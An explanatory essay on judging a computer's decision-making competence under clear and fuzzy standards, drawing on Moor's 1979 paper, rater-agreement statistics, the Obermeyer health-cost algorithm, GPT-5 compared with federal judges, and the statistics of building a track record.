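# How to judge a computer's competence at making decisions under clear and fuzzy standards

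## Two kinds of decision and two kinds of evidence

Judging a computer's competence at making decisions means working out, from evidence, how well it decides and over what range of cases. People need to do this when they consider letting a computer make a choice that a person would otherwise make, such as which drug to recommend or what mark to give an essay. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor treated competence as something to investigate and described what to look at.

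His main examples were a checkers program and a medical advice program with a couple of hundred rules, and nobody would use either now. But his account depends almost entirely on what a system does rather than how it works, so it applies without much change to a language model, an AI system that learns from a large body of text to produce its own text, including decisions and reasons for them.

### What a computer does when it decides

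Moor distinguishes two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means only selecting a course of action, as when someone picks any card during a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes investigating the possible courses of action, evaluating them, and choosing on that basis. A sceptic might argue that computers make decisions only in the narrow sense, since people can also use a coin to select a course of action without the coin evaluating the options.

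Moor's answer was the checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. Samuel put the number of choices in a complete exploration of the game at about 10<sup>40</sup>, so his program could not follow every line of play to the end. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a polynomial, a weighted sum whose terms each stood for a configuration of pieces and squares. Over many games, some against itself, the program changed the weights and tried other terms from a stockpile, and its play improved. Moor considered this a plain case of deciding in the broad sense. A person could choose moves with the same polynomial, but far more slowly.

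He also argued that making decisions doesn't require consciousness, because people choose their clothes and steer through heavy traffic without noticing that they are deciding anything. Saying that the real decision makers are the people who use the computer confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them, which comes from having the right position and authority. For example, many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, though only one person at a time has the power to make them.

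Competence concerns the ability. Whether to hand over the power is a further matter, and a weighty one, since on Moor's view whoever delegates the power to decide also delegates control. (His own limit was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, which Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, disputes.)

The broad sense also affects what evidence there can be. A coin toss leaves only a result to check, but a system that has weighed alternatives may also be able to give reasons for its choice, which someone can then examine.

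### Competence as an inference

Moor claimed that how good a computer is at a given intellectual activity is "essentially an empirical matter", and that people can gather evidence on it. He argued that there was too little evidence to support the confident predictions made on either side. In 1958 the artificial intelligence researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that machines would "in the visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought significant further progress was extremely unlikely.

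Logic shows that computers cannot make some decisions. For example, no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. But people seem to be no better at this, so for Moor the useful question was how well computers make decisions compared with humans. He wrote that for most intellectual activities, nobody yet knew whether computers would catch up. That part of his claim is now out of date. In chess, the method Moor recommended gave an answer in 1997, when the computer Deep Blue won a six-game series against the world champion Garry Kasparov, as IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* recounts.

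Moor defined competence as "the ability to perform at a given level of accomplishment", so calling a computer competent means little unless we specify both the task and the level. One example in his paper is DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules using data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts the fragments of a substance by mass. DENDRAL was an expert on certain families of molecules, even compared with the best human chemists, but over most of chemistry it chose hypotheses at a novice level or worse.

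An assessor has to infer ability from performance, but someone can perform well without having the ability or perform badly despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case similar to the anxious student's, in which a language model takes a false-belief test. This test checks whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken about a fact. A model may fail it because it cannot put its answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the ability.

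Both works use "competence" as cognitive scientists do, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, to mean the knowledge or capacity that underlies behaviour. Moor means less by the word. His usage is closer to a philosophical definition that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried".

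On either reading, the assessor has to infer competence. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating a benchmark score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task. They also showed by experiment that the performance an evaluator reports can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions. Government evaluators have come to a similar view. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It calls what an evaluation aims to assess the "measurement construct", and its glossary describes this as an abstract concept that is not directly measurable.

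### Clear and fuzzy standards

According to Moor, a decision maker's performance provides two kinds of evidence about its competence. One is its record of correct and incorrect decisions over a stated set of cases, and the other is the justifications it gives for those decisions. How much each should count depends on the kind of decision and the circumstances, and Moor describes two extremes.

Under a clear standard, an assessor can class every decision, or every series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. Moor's example is betting on a horse to win. After a number of races, preferably in varied conditions, the assessor can judge the bettor by his record. The bettor's reasons then hardly matter, because being unable to explain his method does not count against him if he keeps winning, and a good explanation does not make up for repeated losses.

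The phrase about a series of decisions covers cases like checkers, where it is often hard to call a single move right or wrong but clear whether the moves of a whole game led to a win.

Under a fuzzy standard, at least some of the possible decisions can't be sorted this way. Choosing a career is an example for many people, since they can't live out the careers they turned down and compare. Grading is another of Moor's examples. It may be impossible to count how many of a professor's grades were correct, but a colleague can read the reasons for a particular grade and judge whether they are sound. As the standard gets fuzzier, a clear record becomes harder to establish and the justifications matter more.

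Moor allowed an exception to this rule. Justifications can matter under a clear standard too if there is no record, as with someone who has never placed a bet and can be judged only on his reasons. They can also matter if the assessor has reason to distrust the record, for instance because the system had already seen the test questions.

Many decisions lie between the extremes, though a standard can count as fuzzy when only some cases are in dispute. Moor's example of a computer deciding under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs, and even there experts disagreed about the right therapy only in some cases. The closest distinction in current testing practice is the one the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science draws between multiple-choice and "open-ended" evaluations. Open-ended evaluations have many possible correct responses, often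 in fields where objective grading criteria are difficult to define. This distinction matches Moor's only loosely, because it classifies test formats rather than decisions. For example, a hospital can put a disputed choice of therapy into a multiple-choice test, but experts will still disagree about the right answer.

The two kinds of evidence also differ in how many decisions they cover, a difference Moor's rule does not emphasize. A record shows how well a decision maker does over many cases, but not whether a particular decision is good. A justification applies to a single decision, so someone can check it before anyone acts on that decision. But one good justification is weak evidence about the quality of later decisions.

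### One win is not a record

Moor wrote that Samuel's program had beaten a checkers champion. He found this impressive but added that the program would need a substantial record of play against varied opponents to establish its competence. He was right to ask for more, because the program's games against strong opponents went badly.

The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which quotes at length from a book by the checkers programmer Jonathan Schaeffer, traces the story to a single game against Robert Nealey in 1962. IBM billed Nealey as a former Connecticut champion, but he did not win that title until four years later. Schaeffer analyzed the game with his own much stronger program, Chinook, and found it even until Nealey made a losing sixteenth move. Samuel's program then blundered, and Nealey missed a chance to draw.

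In a six-game rematch by post, Nealey won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Including its earlier win against Nealey, the program's record over fifteen games was one win, five draws and nine losses. It could easily beat novices, so it was competent, but at a much lower level than its fame suggested.

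The fame lasted anyway. Schaeffer recalls asking a member of a Canadian research funding agency in 1992 why it had turned down his checkers project. The reply began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

### Looking inside the machine

Besides performance, Moor accepted evidence about how the computer works internally, which an assessor might get by reading its program. He thought this evidence useful but in principle not essential, because we can infer competence from good enough performance alone. People judge one another this way all the time, because they have no access to anyone else's inner workings.

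In practice, he saw two good uses for inspection. The first is when the assessor needs a justification that the computer cannot supply. The second is during development, because a well-thought-out program may not perform as its programmer expected, and one that generally performs well may contain hidden bugs.

The remark about bugs is slightly at odds with the claim that inspection is unnecessary, since a bug that stays hidden through a long run of good decisions can't be found from the record of those decisions. Moor could answer that a larger and more varied record would reveal the bug, and in principle it would. But an assessor with a few hundred cases and a deadline may not be able to collect such a record, and so has more reason to worry about hidden bugs.

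Moor thought we should establish whether the basis of a computer's decisions, meaning whatever inside the system actually produces them, can reliably generate a reasonable level of performance, including justifications where those are relevant. He did not think it helpful to ask whether the computer decides on the same basis as a human, because the answer can almost always be yes or no, depending on the description. Samuel's program, for example, looked ahead as a human player does, but it also used a polynomial, which a human player does not. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had objected that computers decide on bases no human being should accept. In his reply, Moor distinguished basis from justification, a distinction that is needed because a system can offer a reason that had no part in producing its decision.

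### Two questions and an order of work

Moor held that people should give no weight to "the computer says so" until someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence. He wanted people to ask, whenever a computer makes decisions, what kind of competence it is supposed to have and how anyone has demonstrated it.

Moor gives the example of a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. Even a flawless record at that task would be no evidence about whether the company should lay off a fifth of its staff, or by what criterion. Moor worried about deception, but also that the computer's immediate users may accept its output too uncritically even when no one is deceiving them.

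Demonstrating competence convincingly usually also requires a baseline and a blind evaluation. A baseline is the performance of an alternative, whether a person, a simple rule or chance, with which the assessor compares the record. Whether three winners in ten races is good betting depends, for example, on how often the favourite wins. In a blind evaluation, the judges do not know who or what made each decision, so their opinion of computers cannot bias their verdicts.

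In recent guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to settle why they are evaluating, then exactly what they want to measure, then whether the test measures it, all before they run anything. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US government's standards institute, presents a draft with three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's document does not cover how to interpret results. With Moor's weighing rule added for that step, an assessor's work runs as follows.

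1. Name the task, the level of accomplishment it calls for, and the part of the decision that the computer really makes.
2. Find out whether the standard is clear, fuzzy or somewhere between, if need be separately for different parts of the task.
3. Wherever decisions can be right or wrong, build a record over a stated set of cases and compare it with a baseline.
4. Check whether that record deserves trust before drawing anything from it.
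5. Where qualified people dispute the right answer, put the decisions to a panel of experts, blind if possible.
6. Test the justifications, and give them more weight the fuzzier the standard is or the weaker the record.
7. Decide whether this kind of decision requires reasons however good the record turns out to be.

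## Finding out whether a decision has a clear standard

Most of the tasks that people now give to computers are harder to classify than Moor's two extremes, betting on horses and choosing a career. The assessor has to try applying the standard to find out how clear it is.

To find out whether a decision has a clear standard, the assessor writes down what would make the decision correct and asks several qualified people to classify the same outcomes independently. The assessor then measures how far they agree and checks whether what they counted is what people wanted to know. If the standard holds up at every step, it is clear enough to support a track record. If it doesn't, the reason matters, because some kinds of fuzziness can be fixed and others can't.

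### Writing the standard down

A standard is clear if a trained stranger could use it to mark each decision right or wrong from the case files, without asking its author what it meant. Suppose a program decides which patients in an emergency department a doctor should see first. "The most urgent patients go first" is a sensible aim, but nobody could use it to mark last week's decisions. "A decision was correct if every patient who needed treatment within the hour got it" is better, but someone still has to say what counts as needing treatment, and whether to judge that from what was known on arrival or from what the doctors found later.

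Even experts, the obvious people to write such a statement, may write criteria that don't match how they actually judge. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals generated from patents for qualities such as technical validity and market size. They asked the experts to describe their scoring criteria, then adjusted a language model to imitate each expert, sometimes with those criteria and sometimes with only the expert's professional background. Adding the criteria made the model worse at predicting the scores of seven of the nine experts. In the worst case, its rate of exact matches fell from about 32% to 18%.

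Lin and colleagues suggest that much of what the experts knew was tacit. They also note that the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so some of the criteria may have been rationalizations. The model was also small, and a stronger one might have made better use of the same descriptions. The result is a reason to test a written standard on people who did not write it before relying on it.

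### Measuring agreement

The raters should work alone, and the evaluation should be blind. They should record their verdicts before discussing them, because otherwise the assessor may be measuring how persuasive one rater is.

The simplest measure of rater agreement is the percentage of outcomes on which two raters give the same verdict. This can flatter them. If both call most outcomes correct, they will often agree even if neither has looked at the cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement the raters reached with the agreement to expect from chance:

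κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed proportion of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

Suppose that two raters class 100 outcomes, that each calls 70 of them correct, and that they agree on 80.

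| | Second rater: correct | Second rater: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater: correct** | 60 | 10 |
| **First rater: incorrect** | 10 | 20 |

By chance, both raters would say "correct" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the outcomes and "incorrect" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Although the raters agreed on 80% of the outcomes, their agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect.

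Kappa can mislead too, especially when one verdict is rare. If each rater called 95 of the 100 outcomes correct and they agreed on 92, chance agreement would be 0.905 and kappa only about 0.16. The raters would disagree on fewer cases than before, but they would hardly agree on which decisions were bad. If the system seldom fails, the assessor may care only about those decisions, so it helps to report the whole table alongside kappa.

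Two other measures are common. Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters, allows for missing verdicts, and can treat small disagreements on a graded scale as less serious than large ones. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is used for numerical scores. It estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the things scored, rather than from the raters or error.

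All of these have conventional cut-offs, but none marks the point at which a standard becomes clear. Since a few hard cases can make a standard fuzzy, the 20 disputed outcomes in the example deserve more attention than the 0.52. They may all be of one kind. For example, if the raters split only on patients with chest pain, the assessor can keep a record for everyone else and treat chest pain separately.

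### Why qualified people disagree

A low kappa can have at least three causes, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes there is a fact of the matter that nobody knows yet. Two doctors may disagree about whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, but a biopsy can tell them. Whether a borrower will repay a loan is uncertain on the day of the decision and known a few years later. The remedy is to wait or to get a better test. (Some outcomes never come to light, because the decision itself prevents anyone from observing them, which is a problem for the record.)

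The raters may also be careless or inconsistent. To check, the assessor can give them some of the same cases again a few weeks later, in a different order. Raters who often contradict their own earlier verdicts are unlikely to agree with one another, so their disagreement is poor evidence that the decision lacks a clear standard. Clearer instructions, more time and more practice may help.

Language models that serve as raters have this problem too. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that a model may decide that an answer breaks a rule when it checks that rule alone, but find no violation when the rule is part of a longer list. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, did this with an answer that encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. The models were almost always more lenient with the longer list.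 Prompting them to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did.

Finally, people may disagree about what is good. Two doctors can accept the same forecast for a patient and each judge consistently, yet one may give more weight to length of life and the other to comfort. More evidence or practice may not resolve their disagreement. Someone with the authority can choose between the two views, or the assessor can report results under each. Otherwise the standard stays fuzzy, and the assessor has to rely more on justifications.

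Law has many cases of this last kind. In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, 2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr name three features that can force a judge to fall back on contested values. These are novelty, where the law did not anticipate the facts; imprecision, where the facts are settled but it is still unclear which side of the legal line the case falls on; and incommensurability, where the judge must weigh considerations that have no common scale. Imprecision can look like careless judging, because raters who read a vague phrase differently will seem erratic. Rewriting the phrase may fix the problem. But if the raters then argue about which new wording to use, they were probably disagreeing about values from the start.

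In practice these causes mix, and the easiest way to separate them is to deal with missing facts and unstable verdicts first. If raters still disagree once they have the facts and each gives stable verdicts, the most likely remaining explanation is that their values differ.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, measured how much experts agreed on a task where most people would hope for a good deal of agreement. The researchers wrote messages like those that people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm. They used a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria), had practised with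 it together for 90 minutes, and did not know which model had produced which reply.

Agreement was poor on every factor. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the researchers followed a convention that counts anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs only to 0.223 to 0.556. Psychiatrists often disagree about human patients too. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of psychiatry's diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

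According to the paper's abstract, replies about suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists most, but in the detailed results, replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations divided them slightly more. The average distance of the scores from their mean was 0.602 points for those replies, 0.598 for replies about suicide and 0.566 for replies about self-harm. It was lowest, at 0.461, for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the cases where a bad reply could do the most damage.

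The researchers attribute the disagreement to different but defensible views of good care. Part of their evidence is that the disagreement tended to go in one direction. One psychiatrist, Rater A, gave a higher score than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%. The widest gap was on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which concerns how clearly a reply states the limits of what an AI system can offer. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this factor, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

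Interviews after the scoring helped explain why the raters disagreed. Rater C gave high marks only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. In general, A looked first for possible harm, B asked whether the reply would keep someone engaged and lead them to seek help, and C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Rater B also said that there is no objective test for a good response. The researchers doubt that more discussion would have produced a real consensus, since one of the psychiatrists would have had to give up a considered position.

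Three raters can show that such disagreement happens, but not how common it is. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof that needs repeating with other panels. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, we can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. A steady gap between two raters would also appear if one of them simply marked more harshly.

The study also provides less evidence about the other causes of disagreement than its conclusion suggests. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so we don't know how consistently they would have scored the same reply. Two of the eight factors, the severity and the likelihood of harm, are at least partly predictions about what would happen to a user, so disagreement about them may reflect missing facts as much as different values. The explanations given in the interviews could also be rationalizations,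 as could those in the questionnaires on business proposals.

The researchers cite Rater C's scores, which were the lowest for quality and the highest for potential harm, as evidence that C had a coherent outlook. But in one place the paper describes a higher harm score as meaning more harm, and in another it describes 5 as the best score on every factor. If the second description is right, the argument fails, because Rater C thought the replies were less harmful than the other two raters did.

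The principled reading is therefore convincing for boundaries, where the scores and the interviews fit together closely, and less so for the other factors. Even for boundaries, the assessor can split this very unreliable factor into two separate scores. The first would cover whether a reply tells the user that it comes from an AI, which almost anyone can check. The second would cover whether it should, which is disputed and depends on a policy that someone has to choose.

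### When the thing counted is not the thing wanted

Good agreement is not enough either, because the raters may agree about the wrong thing. Assessors often use a stand-in measure, something easy to count, in place of what they want to know. In the emergency department, for instance, hospital records show who received treatment within the hour, which is not quite the same as who needed it.

The best-known example comes from Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and additional appointments. To find the patients with the greatest health needs, the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasonable-sounding assumption that sicker people cost more to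 treat.

The program predicted costs well. Black and white patients with the same risk score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care. The scores therefore understated how much care Black patients needed relative to white patients, even though the program did not use race as an input. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from about 18% to 47%.

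No agreement statistic would have revealed the problem, because two clerks adding up the same bills would reach almost the same totals every time, and their kappa would be close to 1. The standard "predict next year's costs correctly" is clear, but the hospitals were trying to answer a different question.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by measuring patients' health from their records of illness and comparing it with the scores. They also trained new predictors on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the program's maker, they then showed that a target combining health with cost reduced the bias by 84%.

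An assessor can copy this approach on a small scale, starting by listing what could change the stand-in without changing the real target. Health costs, for example, also depend on access to doctors, prices and insurance. The assessor then measures the real target on a sample of cases, even if that takes a lot of work, and looks for groups in which the stand-in doesn't match it. An average over everyone may hide the mismatch.

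Sometimes people disagree about what the target should be, and then no sample can show whether the stand-in is a good one. Hospitals could agree that they cared about illness more than bills, but agreement on what a court decision should achieve is much harder to reach.

### GPT-5 and the federal judges

In their 2026 paper *Silicon Formalism*, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran report that the language model GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, while 61 US federal judges did so 52% of the time. These results are a track record under a clear standard, with the judges as the human baseline, in only one half of the experiment.

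The judges' results come from an earlier experiment, reported in Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). Each judge had 50 minutes to decide one version of a single invented dispute over a car accident. The versions differed in a few details. The accident had happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, both parties lived in the other state, and the judge had to say which state's law applied. Posner and Saran gave the dispute to language models, so GPT-5's perfect score covers repeated runs of variations on one problem, not a broad sample of the cases that judges hear.

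In half of the experiment, the judge read that the court sat in Wyoming, where the law of the place of the accident applies. This standard is clear because it can be written in one line, and any two lawyers who knew where the accident happened would agree on which decisions were correct. Klerman and Spamann report that about 77% of the judges followed it, and we can call the other decisions errors. Some of the judges who made them may have wanted to avoid a cap on damages that they thought unfair, but the rule did not allow it.

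The other half placed the court in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The judge has to weigh the place of the accident against where the parties live and other connections. Fewer than half of the judges reached the result the researchers had classed as following the law. Posner and Saran count the other results as errors, for consistency with the earlier experiment, but add that they may not be true lawlessness. A judge who departs from the surface reading of a flexible standard may be using the discretion it grants.

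So the same answer can be a mistake in one court and a legitimate judgment in the other. Some evidence suggests that the South Dakota judges were not really weighing anything. In a summary published by Lutzi (2023), the two experimenters note that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule. They may have done so out of habit, which would be an error. But the place of the accident is also one of the connections that the standard tells judges to consider, and a judge could have decided that it mattered most. The verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it would help to give the judges a similar case again and to ask them which test they thought they were applying.

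Even the 52% figure is hard to interpret. If the two groups of judges were about equal in size and 77% of the Wyoming group followed the law, an overall rate of 52% would mean that only about 27% of the South Dakota group did. That gap would be strong evidence that rules constrain judges more than flexible standards do. Yet Klerman and Spamann describe their evidence for this as weak at best, and Posner and Saran found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The most likely explanation is that the two papers counted correct decisions slightly differently. Anyone using the judges as a baseline would need to resolve this first.

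GPT-5 was just as consistent under the flexible standard as under the rule, but this doesn't show that the flexible standard had a right answer. In an experiment described in Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, researchers asked five models whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time, so both models were very consistent even though they usually gave opposite advice.

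An earlier experiment raises the same difficulty more sharply. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 federal judges had already decided. The materials varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected both GPT-4o and law students, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and no change to the prompt made GPT-4o behave more like them.

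If sympathy is legally irrelevant, the judges did badly. A Washington Post column, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the result might show either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. Posner has doubts about counting strict adherence to the law as good judging. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the law school's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students apply the law in the same rigid way and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" On that view, the rate of legally correct decisions is a proxy for good judging, and possibly a poor one.

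In the original experiment, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendants' characteristics, and discussed precedent, other legal points and policy instead. This makes it harder to defend the judges as wise, because a judge who thought that mercy was a proper part of the decision could have said so. Perhaps the judges believed mercy was proper but knew they were not supposed to admit it in an opinion, or perhaps they did not notice that the defendants' characteristics had influenced them.

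Someone assessing GPT-5 could therefore record its Wyoming answers as right or wrong, noting that they all concern one narrow problem. The South Dakota answers show how often the model agreed with the researchers' reading of the law. Before calling those answers correct, the assessor would need evidence that qualified lawyers, working independently, arrive at the same reading.

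## Building a record of right and wrong decisions

If qualified people can apply a standard consistently, an assessor can count right and wrong decisions. The assessor first has to choose what to score as one decision, which cases to include, what to compare the result with, how many decisions to collect, and how much each kind of error matters. Changing these choices can turn a good record into a bad one even if the computer behaves the same way.

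### What counts as one decision

Scoring checkers by the game, as Moor did, can hide bad decisions within a game. In the 1962 game that made Samuel's program famous, its 25th move threw away a winning position. Samuel annotated that move as "le coup de maître", a masterstroke, and his opponent, Nealey, praised the machine for playing the ending without a misstep. Both remarks appear in Schaeffer's account on the University of Alberta's page. A much stronger program showed that they were wrong, but only decades later.

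Scoring each move in a game may require a judge who is better than both players, while scoring the final result requires only the rules. Moves in the same game also affect one another, so if one early mistake forces ten bad replies, counting eleven errors exaggerates the problem. It usually makes sense to score the unit whose result people care about, such as the game, and to look at smaller units, such as moves, to find out what went wrong.

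With language models, the assessor also has to decide how many tries make up one decision. The models usually choose their words partly at random, so they may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers assembled 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the researchers tested 18 models on them.

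The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough.

A single-try score of 97% could come from two different kinds of system. One always fails the same 3% of questions, so its users can learn which questions not to give it. The other has a 3% chance of failing any question. If its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97<sup>4</sup>) and completes a twenty-step task without error only 54% of the time. The 100% score suggests that the best models are closer to the second kind, since they could usually answer the questions they sometimes got wrong. But their errors weren't spread evenly, as 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

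How strict the assessor should be depends on how the model will be used. If a person will read several drafts and pick one, one good draft may be enough. If the model approves payments unattended, the assessor should ask each question several times and count it as passed only if every answer is right.

### Which cases go in

A record shows how well the computer decided the cases in it, so those cases should resemble the ones the computer will face. The simplest way to do this is to define the full set of cases it will face, draw a random sample from that set, and fix the sample before seeing any results.

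According to Schaeffer, the editors of a book on artificial intelligence had asked Samuel for a paper with an appendix on his program's best game, and he arranged the games against Nealey, including the famous one, with that in mind. A best game fairly shows what a program can do, but it is weak evidence of how the program usually plays.

The choice of test questions can also make a system look worse than it is. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but a model's score on their test probably understates how often it answers ordinary easy questions correctly.

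A random sample may not include enough cases of a rare kind. If 5% of a hospital's patients are children, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten. The assessor can instead take 100 adults and 100 children, then weight the results by each group's share of the hospital's patients. If the computer is right for 90% of the adults and 70% of the children, its overall rate is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 89%. The unweighted average, 80%, would understate the overall rate, and 89% alone would not show how much worse the computer does with children. It is better to report the rates for adults and children alongside the weighted total.

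Repeating one case many times, as in the GPT-5 experiment, does not add variety.

### Something to compare it with

A very simple rule can be hard to beat. In the earlier example of a program that decides which emergency patients need a doctor urgently, if only 50 of 1,000 patients are urgent, a rule that calls nobody urgent is right 95% of the time. An assessor should always work out early what such a rule would score, since it takes only a few minutes.

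Human baselines take more work, and some are based on only a few people. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems for language models, lists a human score of 83.7%, based on nine people, and a score of 81.9% for Claude Fable. If individual scores typically varied by about 10 points, the nine-person average would be uncertain by nearly 8 points either way, far more than the 1.8-point gap. The SimpleBench team has since struck out its statement that people outperform every model tested.

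The comparison is much more precise if the computer and the baseline decide the same cases. Suppose a program and a doctor each judge the same 1,000 patients, with these results.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Program right** | 620 | 80 |
| **Program wrong** | 50 | 250 |

The program was right 700 times and the doctor 670 times on the same 1,000 patients. The assessor can ignore the 870 patients on whom both were right or both were wrong. Of the other 130, the program alone was right on 80 and the doctor alone on 50. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. If the scores had come from two separate groups of patients, a gap as large as 700 to 670 would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Testing both on the same patients therefore gives much stronger evidence from the same number of decisions, though only about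 this doctor.

### How many decisions are enough

A computer that was right in 70 of 100 cases may not have a true success rate of 70%, meaning the rate it would show over a very large number of similar cases. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval. The method behind a 95% interval is one that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a proportion, a good choice is Wilson's formula:

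(p + z<sup>2</sup>/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z<sup>2</sup>/4n<sup>2</sup>)) / (1 + z<sup>2</sup>/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of decisions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 70 right out of 100, the interval runs from about 60% to 78%. With 700 out of 1,000, it runs from about 67% to 73%. If doctors are right 65% of the time, the record of 1,000 decisions is good evidence that the computer is better than they are, but 100 decisions are too few to tell.

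Ten times as many decisions made the interval only about three times narrower, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of decisions. An assessor needs four times as many decisions to halve the uncertainty.

When failures are rare, a record may contain none even though the failure rate isn't zero. If each decision fails independently with probability f, the chance of n decisions without a failure is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit of f ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. So after 3,000 independent decisions without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000. A single failure among them would raise the limit to about 1 in 630. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million decisions would take about three million decisions without a failure, which is out of reach for most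 assessors unless the system is already in wide use.

Both calculations assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. The 544 questions in the test by Kelly and colleagues form 136 families, and a model that fails one variant is more likely to fail the others in its family. When calculating an interval, the number of independent pieces of evidence is therefore between 136 and 544. Asking each question four times adds even less independent evidence than adding variants does.

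Samuel's program shows how much a very small record can establish. Its one win against Nealey in 1962 was compatible with almost any level of skill, since even a player who beat him only one time in twenty would sometimes win the first game. After the rematch, the two were even, with one win each in seven games. That result fits Nealey being a fairly strong amateur and the program being about as strong, which is much less exciting than the news that a machine had beaten a master.

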